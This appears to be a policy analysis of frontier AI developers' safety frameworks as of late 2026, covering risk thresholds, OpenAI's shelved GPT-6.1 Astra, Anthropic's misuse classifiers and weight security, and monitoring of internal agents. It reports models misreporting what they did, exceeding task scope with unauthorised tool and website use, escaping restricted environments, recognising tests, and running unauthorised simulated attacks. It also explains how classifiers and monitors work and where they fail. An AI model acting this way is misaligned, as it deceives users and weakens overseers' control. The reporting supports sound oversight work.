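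Meta's new framework still includes a duty to withhold. Meta will continue to develop a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also writes that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more people to work with the model. If Meta is right, it could rarely meet its own conditions, and the new rule would have much the same effect as the old one. But Meta may proceed if it later decides that it can secure the model.

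Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version of its framework "more rigorous", and in several ways it is. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now a model generally reaches the high level if it would be a material factor in one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk, named the people who make the decisions and detailed what it would report. Meta promises to justify changes to the framework in its change log, but the entry for this version gives no reason for dropping "Stop".

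### How much risk is acceptable

xAI's written promise covers more stages than Amazon's or Google DeepMind's. xAI says it will develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, but it gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not say who decides.

The previous version, xAI (2025), did contain figures. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The model also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. This limit was very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, but an outsider could run the test on a public model and compare the result with xAI's promise. The new standard may be stricter in practice, but it has no figure that outsiders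 can check.

Meta still publishes some numerical thresholds. Its tests for cyberattacks begin with simple puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% within ten attempts in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and will not deploy the model before completing harder tests. In one of these, the model must break through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

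Meta is less demanding about safeguards. In its example for biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on the BioTIER benchmark, but only 40% of the time under typical attacks on its safeguards. Meta calls the example illustrative and may demand more of a more capable model, but the figures show readers how much failure it might tolerate.

### Google DeepMind's rule for models that can evade oversight

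Most of these thresholds concern people who misuse a model, but Google DeepMind also has a rule for misaligned models. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in the AI policy archive AGORA, records that Google already addressed monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. In April 2026 Google reorganised this part of the framework around a new "tracked capability level", a threshold for risks that are significant but not severe.

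A model reaches this level when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Because the threshold depends on these abilities, a model that has never misbehaved can reach it.

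Reaching it obliges Google to carry out periodic risk assessments, but not to start monitoring. The assessments must cover high-risk internal deployments and may consider the model's tendencies, its abilities and the company's defences. If Google judges the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards. It gives monitoring the chain of thought in high-risk deployments as an example, but may choose others. It has not said how often it will repeat the assessments or what coverage and recall a monitor would need.

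Suppose Google uses a model to write the code that trains its successor, and finds that the model can get around basic oversight. Under its framework, Google could still continue without new monitoring if it concluded that the model was very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. But that conclusion would probably rest partly on the model's behaviour in tests, and a model that understands its situation may recognise a test. xAI warned in 2025 that models might change their behaviour when they recognise one, and Meta now tests whether they can. The evidence Google could use to justify skipping new monitoring is therefore least reliable for the models this rule is meant to cover.

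Google's requirements become stricter at two higher thresholds. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. At both thresholds, Google must write a safety case, and its governance function must accept the remaining risk before release or high-risk internal use. The safeguards may include monitoring, but Google does not specify a minimum for these thresholds either.

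An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard for misuse but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph in which Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't say who makes the final decision.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

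Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company must delay depends partly on its competitors, while Google DeepMind considers competitors when it judges the risk of misuse. To decide whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. It then assesses how much risk a release would add, partly by checking whether another public model is equally capable but less well protected. If so, it may consider the added risk low.

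This reasoning is sound for a single release, because a user who is refused by Google's model could use the competitor's instead. But it lets the least careful company weaken the standard for the rest, and Google does not promise to disclose when it has relied on a competitor's weak safeguards.

Microsoft may also consider how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weights models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search. As public tools improve, a new model must be more capable before it counts as adding much. Several companies could each add a little danger and stay within their rules while the total kept growing. Meta avoids part of this problem by comparing its models with what attackers could do without general-purpose AI.

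### Broken promises and promises too vague to break

The promise to publish a framework by early 2025 was clear enough for anyone to check without access to the companies. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published one. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories were not on the list. If the list was complete, those eight had broken their promise.

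The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is much harder to assess. If Google or xAI releases a model after judging its risk acceptable, a critic can call the judgement poor but cannot show that the company broke its promise. Amazon differs in that its written framework is narrower than the Seoul promise, but it would break the Seoul promise only if it continued to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its own threshold.

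In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic ranked first overall, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies that failed were the Seoul signatories xAI and Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These grades compare the quality of companies' safety work, so they don't show whether a company kept its promises.

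An outsider trying to show a breach of the central Seoul promise would need a company's own finding that a risk exceeded its threshold and evidence that the company trained or deployed the model anyway. The public can see a release but not the finding or the training run. Meta's release reports should reveal part of its reasoning, though Meta may redact them. Meta will give the authorities summaries of its assessments of internal use only "as appropriate". Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model crosses a main threshold and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, but Google decides whether a model meets those conditions.

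The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and neither they nor the five frameworks set a penalty for violations. Any penalty beyond damage to a company's reputation would have to come from laws such as those in California and New York, which Microsoft cites among its reasons for revising its framework in 2026. Meta and Microsoft promise to protect employees who report violations internally. The companies can change their frameworks, and Microsoft allows itself up to 30 days after adopting a material revision to publish it.

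## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, five months before it signed the Seoul commitments. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model had done badly in safety tests. This decision is only loosely related to the framework, because OpenAI shelved the model for how it behaved and the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do.

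### From four scores to two thresholds

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI called a beta, covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. OpenAI would score each frontier model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if none of those scores was critical. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute doubled, and to have independent parties audit the results.

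In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four scores with two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to such harm.

| Category | High | Critical |
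|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or does the full engineering work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
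| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, along with several abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, such as concealing what a model can do during tests and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promised to study these categories but set no threshold at which any of them would stop a release.

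Before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough, which is the closest it has come to Anthropic's original promise to pause. The rule for releases became harder to check in 2025, when OpenAI began using a judgement instead of a score that an auditor could have recalculated.

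On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach. OpenAI notes in the new document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, does not depend on legal compute thresholds, and includes some practices that the law does not require. Failing to follow those practices might therefore carry no legal penalty.

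### Who decides, and what competitors can change

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends what to do. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. As at Anthropic, nobody outside the company has to approve the decision.

The 2025 revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

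The clause is narrower than its equivalent in Anthropic's current policy, which can free Anthropic from its duty to delay because of a careless competitor that hasn't yet released anything. OpenAI can relax its requirements only after a competitor's release, which is public, and it must announce the change. Relaxing them secretly would break this promise, but outsiders might not notice a small reduction because the requirements were never precise enough.

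Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after its closest competitor, Anthropic, had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI has since proposed common rules for all developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December, describes a proposal under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards at a series of agreed thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, but it did not say where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass the check.

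### The first Critical model

OpenAI faced its strictest rule in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

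By then OpenAI had also paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It restarted the largest of the paused runs on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

This sequence is consistent with OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards, but it does not prove that OpenAI kept the promise. The company wrote the new requirements, decided when it had met them, and announced the Critical designation four days after the run restarted. While the run was paused, smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. To tell whether OpenAI broke the promise, an outsider would need to know when it first had enough evidence to call the model Critical and what training it did after that.

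Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered it outdated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to the early evidence about Astra. The stricter approach included new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

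On the day news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

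### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal was first to report the story, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to Zeff. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects.

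One problem was honesty, because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

If a user asks such a model to repair a program, it might send the user's private code to an outside service without permission, then report that it did all the work locally. The false report makes the overstepping more dangerous because the user doesn't learn that there is anything to put right.

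Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In an Associated Press story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain linked the problem to one of the model's strengths, its increased persistence in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, OpenAI had again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

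CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, also covered the decision but attributed the news to the Journal. The extra coverage therefore adds little evidence, since all the reports rely on information from OpenAI, and most of the detail comes from Jain.

NPR called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Each description is partly right. OpenAI gave up this version of the model, but according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the failings.

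### Did the framework require the decision?

The framework's thresholds cover a model's ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They don't cover the two faults Jain described, dishonesty and overstepping instructions, which can occur at any level of ability. On this reading, OpenAI's managers chose to withhold a model that the framework would have let them release.

The framework could still have indirectly required OpenAI to shelve the release. OpenAI had already designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra presumably needed equally strong safeguards. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI considered the danger from misaligned models as well as from malicious users, and it accepted evidence that a model reliably follows instructions as one way to show that the danger is low. If OpenAI relied on such evidence to justify releasing Astra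 models, the poor results for GPT-6.1 would have removed part of its argument, and it could not have released the model until it replaced that part.

Jain's explanation fits a choice by management better than a requirement of the framework. "We have an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment," she told reporters, according to NPR, whose quotes from her don't mention the framework. If a written rule had stopped the release, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because that would have shown the rule working. OpenAI probably applied a standard that went beyond its published thresholds. In that case, releasing the model would not have clearly broken any promise, and OpenAI is not bound to make the same decision next time.

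Jackson considers it unlikely that the decision was a publicity stunt, although a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, some users threatened to move to Anthropic, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. These disadvantages make OpenAI's explanation more credible, but the company kept the base model and so gave up much less than it would have by abandoning the whole project.

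Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. Less careful competitors have strong incentives to release their models anyway, so he wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. One reader replied that only the company that made a model can decide not to release it. But a regulator with a veto would still leave OpenAI free to withhold a model, because the veto would only block releases that the regulator considered unsafe.

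### What outsiders could see

Anyone could check that GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear in ChatGPT or Codex in October, but users could not repeat OpenAI's tests because they never got the model. Jain called the bar extremely high without specifying it. The public would have seen the same thing whether OpenAI had shelved a model slightly worse than its predecessor or one far worse.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI used the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as for users. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, and wrote that it had taken such steps for Astra and similar models.

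If GPT-6.1 Astra went through that evaluation and passed, OpenAI's standard for internal use was lower than its standard for release. A lower internal standard might be defensible, but staff would find this model harder to supervise because it tended to misreport its own actions. If it failed, staff should not have used it for ordinary work. An outside assessor could settle this with the evaluation result and the records of internal use, both of which OpenAI holds.

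### GPT-6.2 Astra and the stricter requirements

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Further training can change a model's behaviour without a new pretraining run, so the short interval does not mean that the company lowered its standards. To show that it had fixed the problem, OpenAI would need to report results for GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests of honesty and scope authorization. Outsiders can run their own tests on GPT-6 and 6.2, but they cannot measure how much 6.2 improved on 6.1 because OpenAI withheld 6.1.

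Even if GPT-6.1 Astra compared well with GPT-6 Astra, that might not be very reassuring. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the finding harder to interpret, though it also attacked targets it described as real. If a new model only has to be no worse than its predecessor, the requirement is easier to meet when the predecessor did badly.

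On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protections against both misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

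According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models at the research stage without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The report says the company also has a mechanism to stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

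These claims are much easier to test than a promise of sufficient safeguards. An assessor inside OpenAI could give the instruction and time the response, or try to make a connection from a training environment. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the instruction, so if a monitor takes an hour to notice a problem, the model has an hour and 35 seconds to act. If a model does reach an outside system, that system's owner may have evidence of the failure, and OpenAI would not control that evidence.

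## Filters, restricted access and weight security: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra almost six months later because of how the model itself behaved. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

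Anthropic protects such a model with misuse classifiers, rules about who may use it, and security around the model weights. The classifiers and access rules work only as long as nobody steals the weights.

### A head start for defenders

Finding a software flaw takes the same skills whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a public release would have helped attackers and defenders at once. Anthropic gave defenders access first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that companies including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft could use the model for defensive security work, as could roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers.

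Cloud companies also offered the model, but only to customers on an allow-list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet had priority. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

A head start helps only if people install the fixes, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write code that exploited an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Once attackers have models this capable, users will have very little time to install an update.

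Anthropic's safety framework probably did not require the restriction, because the company had removed cyber operations from it in February. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer seems to have done more than its written thresholds required. The condition for lifting the restriction was that new safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", which includes no figure for outsiders to check.

### How a misuse classifier decides

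A misuse classifier is a small AI model that works alongside the main one. Its developers begin with a constitution, here meaning a written set of rules for what content to allow and block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote one with comments from experts, produced training examples that followed the new rules, retrained the classifier on them, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Under the revised rules, a user can ask what a laboratory result means, but the classifier blocks requests about virology or the design of molecules.

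The trained classifier estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It also blocks ambiguous requests, such as a request to find flaws in a program, because either a defender or an attacker might make them.

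Anthropic's first published filtering system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested it on 5,000 conversations from the company's chat service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next generation of classifiers. A single exchange classifier replaces the separate classifiers. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, so it can stop the model partway through. Because it reads each batch together with the request, it can recognise a harmful answer that would look harmless on its own.

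To compare the two designs fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection. Testers then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, or one per 53,000, and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, or one per 113,000. The new design looks about twice as strong, but the difference would almost have disappeared if testers had found two more vulnerabilities in it.

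The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. One classifier checked every exchange, and a better one, which used about three times as much compute, checked only the roughly 10% that the first had flagged. Average compute per exchange was therefore about 1.3 times that of the first classifier alone, instead of three times if the better one had checked everything. The first classifier can tolerate many false alarms because it passes flagged exchanges to the second instead of refusing them.

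The researchers reduced computation further with a linear probe, which uses numbers the main model already computes as it reads and writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over several consecutive pieces of text so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. The final system checks every exchange with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier.

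This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it blocked nothing. It cost about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. If the older pair added about a quarter to the cost of running a model, the new system would add roughly 1%, so a developer would have little financial reason to leave any traffic unchecked.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single technique that got it to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is encouraging, but the test covered only attacks that the testers thought of and didn't measure the system's recall in real use.

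### One real danger in 500 flags

Suppose a company's model has 10 million conversations a day, ten of them dangerous. Suppose also that its misuse classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the dangerous conversations each day and misses one every two days. It also flags about 5,000 harmless conversations a day, so only about one flag in 500 is correct.

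If the classifier blocks automatically, it wrongly denies an answer to about 5,000 people a day, which may be acceptable among so many conversations. But if the company wants to ban dangerous users or report them to the authorities, a person has to review the flags first, because acting on every flag would punish hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one.

At five minutes per flag, the review would take more than 400 hours a day, the work of about 52 people. Each of them would see a real danger about once a week and might well dismiss it out of habit. A company could use a second classifier to sort the flags. If that classifier discarded 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real dangers, about 260 flags a day would remain. One in 30 would be real, and three people could review them all. The first classifier would still have blocked the dangerous conversations that the second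 one discarded, but nobody would investigate the users behind them.

### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched a successor to Mythos Preview as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). When a classifier was triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted for approved users.

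| Start | Model | Who could use it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, later about 150 more organisations | Defensive security work |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Everyone | A weaker model answers flagged requests |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, with selected biology researchers to follow | Safeguards lifted only in the user's own field |
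| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Everyone | Stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.2 |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass a cybersecurity or life sciences check | Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days by default |

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it made the classifiers very broad, especially in biology. They flagged fewer than 5% of sessions. If the rate were 5% in the example above, the company would get 500,000 flags a day, too many for any staff to review, and at best one in 50,000 would be real. Anthropic could tolerate so many false alarms because a flagged user still got an answer, though from a weaker model.

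After the US government forced both models off the market for nearly three weeks in June, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter cyber classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests than before. On 7 August, by contrast, it announced that revised rules had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Most of this reduction probably came from better treatment of health and education questions, as Anthropic says, but the announcement does not give the classifier's recall before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

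For Mythos 5.2, access checks replace some of the blocking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program and researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days so that it can look for misuse that is spread over many requests and hard to see in any one. Some approved security customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would not retain their data. They may keep it until Anthropic finishes a system that runs the monitoring on data stored by the customer, so for now Anthropic has no 30-day record for some users of its most capable cyber model.

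Restricting access to one model keeps its abilities from the public only for a limited time. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a small set of vetted organisations, but Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells widely, beat it on two cybersecurity benchmarks and one protein design benchmark when Anthropic tested Opus without its safeguards. Anthropic therefore has to rely on classifiers to block abilities in Opus that it had limited to approved users in Mythos.

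### The paused general releases

On 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced the pause on general releases, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported the pause.

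Johnson's article runs this pause together with the six-week delay in pretraining, but the pause on releases has no fixed length.

Anthropic's decision to keep selling Fable 5.2 is consistent with its reasoning, because a classifier can be good enough for one model and not for the next. Suppose each dangerous conversation the classifier misses could do ten times as much harm with the new model. To keep the expected harm the same, the company would have to cut the share of dangerous conversations it misses from 5% to 0.5%. Lowering the threshold alone would block many more harmless requests, so the company may need a better classifier.

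Amodei's statement does not identify the classifiers that fell short or the standard they must meet, so an outsider could not tell from a later launch whether the classifiers had met the standard or the company had lowered it.

### What stolen weights would undo

Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers or access checks, and could train it to stop refusing. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a thief who took one would have both.

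Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the weights on clusters of machines that only approved people and programs can reach. This helps keep out intruders on the company's ordinary network and employees whose work does not involve the weights. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the cluster. If the weights take up two terabytes and no user can send out more than one megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

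These measures work less well against an insider with legitimate access, or against a state that can recruit such insiders and spend years on an attack. In 2025, Anthropic had already removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic still protected its weights only to that standard and treated attacks by states as out of scope. By then Anthropic had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it did not plan to release. Withholding that model prevents customers from misusing it but does not protect its weights from theft.

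Anthropic says it has since tightened internal security to make its models harder to steal, and it wanted better protection before training the next generation, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei gives weight security as one of the two main reasons for delaying pretraining and writes that the next models need a higher standard than the company had at the time.

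### Testing the defences from outside

Anyone with access to Fable can ask it harmless biology questions and count how often a weaker model answers instead. Repeating the test after an update would show whether false alarms had become rarer for those questions, though not for all of Anthropic's traffic. Outsiders can also test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Before the June launch, an external partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and it complied with none of them. Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to report weaknesses in the cyber safeguards.

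Skilled testers can find more in a short test than others find in a much longer one. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the cyber classifiers before and after the June changes and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

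Tests of the public product cannot show how much misuse goes undetected in practice, or whether all traffic passes through the classifiers. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to apply its biology classifiers to some traffic from vendors who supplied human feedback. According to thezvi, the lapse lasted almost a year and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outsiders who tested Claude in the ordinary way would have found the classifiers working, and the public learned of the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic also reported that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. It reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low, but outsiders cannot repeat that review.

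Weight security is harder still to check, since outsiders cannot lawfully try to break in without permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed requiring developers of advanced models to meet strong security standards and undergo regular penetration testing, in which hired experts attempt a break-in. A successful attempt would prove a weakness, but a failed one would show only that one team could not get in with the time and methods it had. A state with far more of both might still succeed. A real theft might leave no public trace, because the original weights would still be on Anthropic's servers and the thief would have reason to keep quiet.

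## Monitoring AI agents inside the company that built them

Misuse classifiers protect the public from people who want dangerous help from a model, but they do little to stop a model from causing harm nobody asked for. Such harm could usually first happen inside the company that built the model, where employees run it as an agent before any public test. These agents write code, run experiments, start other agents and hold credentials for the company's own systems. An agent could delete research data by mistake, and a misaligned one could tamper with its successor's safety tests.

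More capable models do not remove this risk. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one benchmark task only to Slack, the chat service the company uses. The benchmark's own instructions were to publish them on a public website, and the model did so after spending an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had not revealed that this one would persist, and the company paused access.

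### From a record to a stopped agent

To monitor an agent, the company's software first logs what the agent read, its chain of thought, the commands it sent to other programs and what those programs returned. The full record of one task is called a trajectory. A second model reads some or all of the trajectory and scores how worrying it is. At Anthropic, according to thezvi, the monitors check for deception of the user, sabotage of the task, weakened security, attempts to make agents harder to observe, and anything that could contribute to the catastrophes described in the company's risk report. Another filter then discards common false alarms. People review the remaining cases, and they or an automatic system may stop the agent.

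Reading every trajectory takes a lot of compute, so a company may check only a sample. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Anthropic checked a smaller share, and a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates the company disclosed for the period up to mid-July.

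| Internal traffic at Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Possibly high-impact actions by the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
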